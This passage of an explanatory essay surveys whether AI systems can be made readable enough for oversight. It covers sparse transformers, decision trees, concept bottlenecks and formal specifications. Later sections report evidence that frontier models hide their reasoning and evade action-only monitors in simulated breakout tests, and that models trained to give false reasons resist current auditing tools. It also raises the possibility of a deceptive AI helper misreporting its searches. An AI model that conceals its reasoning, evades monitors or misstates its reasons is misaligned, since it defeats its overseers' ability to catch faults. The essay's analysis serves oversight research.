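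People would read the system's explanations, starting with a summary. A person or another AI could then ask why each step in the argument is justified, as scientists do when they review each other's work. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be interpretable for the same reasons that human scientific theories are. However, neural networks would still do the calculations, so readers would need assurance that the explanations match those calculations. Bengio and colleagues rely on the training method to provide it. They describe a research plan and have no finished system whose capability or explanations anyone could test.

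### Language models built to be readable

OpenAI has trained small language models that are easier to read from the start. In an ordinary network, almost every unit connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most of these connections to zero during training, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

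One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. It detects the opening mark, records whether the mark is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and their test confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

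Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, or training a sparse model to imitate a larger one in a narrow area such as deception.

The readers in this study were the researchers themselves, who explained three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to explain. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. That would help someone inspect a single connection, but a capable model would still have a vast number of them.

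### The argument that these proposals share

To different degrees, all these proposals depend on three premises:

1. Someone can put a capable AI system, or the part of it that matters for safety, into a readable form.
2. People can understand that form.
3. People who understand it will catch the faults that matter.

The evidence for the first premise comes from small systems. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when software replaces a network, but nobody has extracted a complete program from a modern language model. Sparse models, which are one route to readability, are inefficient. That doesn't refute Tegmark and Omohundro, because a sparse model is still a network. AI can now write very long formal texts, but people can't read them in practice.

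The nearest evidence on the second premise comes from the capture-the-flag experiments, where people often misjudged even short specifications. Specifications for a household robot would be much longer, but their readers would probably be better trained and have more time, so those results are only a rough guide.

The third premise has some support, but it does not hold for every reader and task. Gao and colleagues found a real fault by understanding a circuit, much as the Pittsburgh team did with the asthma rule. In both cases, experts had time to study one pattern closely. In the apartment experiments, however, people who could see the model's formula were often worse at correcting its large errors.

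The first two premises are also in tension. A fuller description of a more capable system will usually be longer and therefore harder to understand, but shortening it makes it more likely to leave out something that matters.

### When the model lacks the right words

A readable model is sometimes long because its form lacks a concept it needs. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree that has to learn the boundary *y* = *x*. A person can simply say that the answer is yes if *y* is greater than *x*. But an ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it can't compare *y* with *x* directly.

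Suppose a bank wants to flag customers whose debts exceed their savings, and both amounts are spread evenly between €0 and €10,000. A tree with one question could flag everyone with debts over €5,000, which would be wrong for a quarter of customers. With three questions it could do better:

```
Savings under €5,000?
|-- yes: flag if debts are over €2,500
|-- no:  flag if debts are over €7,500
```

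This tree is still wrong for one customer in eight. On a graph, its boundary is a staircase along a diagonal line, and each additional question makes the steps smaller. If the steps are evenly spaced, a tree with an odd number *n* of questions has an error rate of 1 / (2(*n* + 1)).

| Questions in the tree | Customers classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 49 | 1% |
| 499 | 0.1% |

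A reader of the 49-question tree could classify any customer by answering about six questions, but might never notice that the tree compares debts with savings. Sheh and Monteath consider such a tree no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

If someone adds "debts minus savings" as an input, the tree needs only one question and makes no mistakes. An ILP system could likewise learn the rule in one clause if its background knowledge included a predicate for "greater than". But these fixes require someone to know which concept is missing. A highly capable AI might rely on concepts that people have never needed or named, and translating them into familiar terms could be very long, inaccurate or both. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

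Concept-bottleneck models are designed to avoid this problem by fixing the vocabulary in advance. A neural network first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's beak shape and wing colour. A simpler model then identifies the species from these scores alone. People can read the second step and correct a score that is plainly wrong, but the network that produces the scores remains opaque. If the list leaves out something important, the model may become less accurate, or a score labelled "wing colour" may come to carry other useful information, making the label misleading.

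### How defenders reply

One reply is that people don't need to read the system at all. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that program. This solves much of the problem, but people still have to judge whether the specification means what they intended. Ammann acknowledges that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions, which people must check carefully.

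The reply is strongest for narrow properties. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They suggest starting with such problems before trying to specify that an AI must not drive humanity extinct. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits this advice, but it does not settle whether people could check a specification for an AI that acts freely in the world.

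Defenders also expect AI to help people understand what they read. ARIA wants tools that show people unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases where two possible specifications disagree. Some evidence supports showing people concrete cases, since people who judged examples rejected faulty date patterns far more often than people who read the patterns. The evidence is weaker for having AI explain a rule in words, which did not measurably help people in the circuit-testing study.

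The helper might also be mistaken or deceptive. People can fairly safely accept a counterexample from an untrusted AI, because they can check that the specification allows it. But if the AI reports that it found no counterexamples, people have to trust that it searched properly. Ammann lists the reliability and alignment of AI helpers among the programme's open questions.

A more modest reply is that a partly readable model is still better than an opaque one. The bracket circuit supports this, because Gao and colleagues found a fault without understanding the rest of the model. Whether partial understanding is enough depends on whether it covers the parts of the model that could cause harm. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of its units' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Someone who understands those nine knows how the model closes quotations, but not what else the units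 do. Partial understanding could even make oversight worse if it led people to approve a system with faults in the part they had not read.

### Reading what models write

As an alternative to readable models, people or other AI systems can check the reasoning that many language models already write out before they answer for signs of deception or dangerous plans. This reasoning is in ordinary language, and developers don't have to build a less capable model to get it. But it is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a readable model, because nothing guarantees that the written steps produced the answer.

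This kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models solve more and more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In another test, the institute instructed models to break out of weakly secured simulated environments, and recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute concludes that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

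### Looking for a rule inside a language model

If a model's account of itself is missing or false, overseers could try to work out what it is doing from its internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well current tools do this when the right answer is known. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow a different hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a situation, such as whether logging is on and how risky the request is, and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Each tree used one to four of these facts.

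The researchers trained some models to give the true reason for each decision and some to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts. The rest had no training in giving reasons. The readers were also language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used this rule to predict further decisions. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

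| Information available | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, was the most useful of the tools for examining the model's internals, but it raised accuracy by only about four to six percentage points. Circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network affect one another, did not reliably help. Stated reasons were the best source of information when they were true, but false ones left accuracy slightly lower than with no reasons, a difference within the margin of error.

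The tools also worked much better on simple rules. For models without training in reasons, readers using relevance patching reached 96.6% accuracy when the tree had a single question. With four levels of questions, their accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 57.2% when they saw only the ten decisions. Always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60% on some of these trees. Relevance patching was still fairly good at identifying which facts mattered in the larger trees, but readers couldn't work out exactly how the model combined them.

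Zhong and colleagues examined why most tools failed. For relevance patching, over half of the variation in a fact's score depended on whether the hidden rule used that fact. For the other kinds of tool they analysed, almost none of it did. The scores from one common method depended mainly on which fact was being scored, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tested 78 variants and gained only one or two percentage points over relevance patching. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions did almost as well as relevance patching, with 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program did not use the model's internals, but it had the advantage of a built-in assumption that the rule was a tree.

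Human experts might use the tools better than GPT-5.1 did, and a real auditor could choose which cases to test instead of receiving ten at random. But the test was unusually easy in other ways. The hidden rules were short and used clearly named facts, and each model followed its rule at least 95% of the time. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a frontier model would not know which facts to consider, or whether there was a rule to find.
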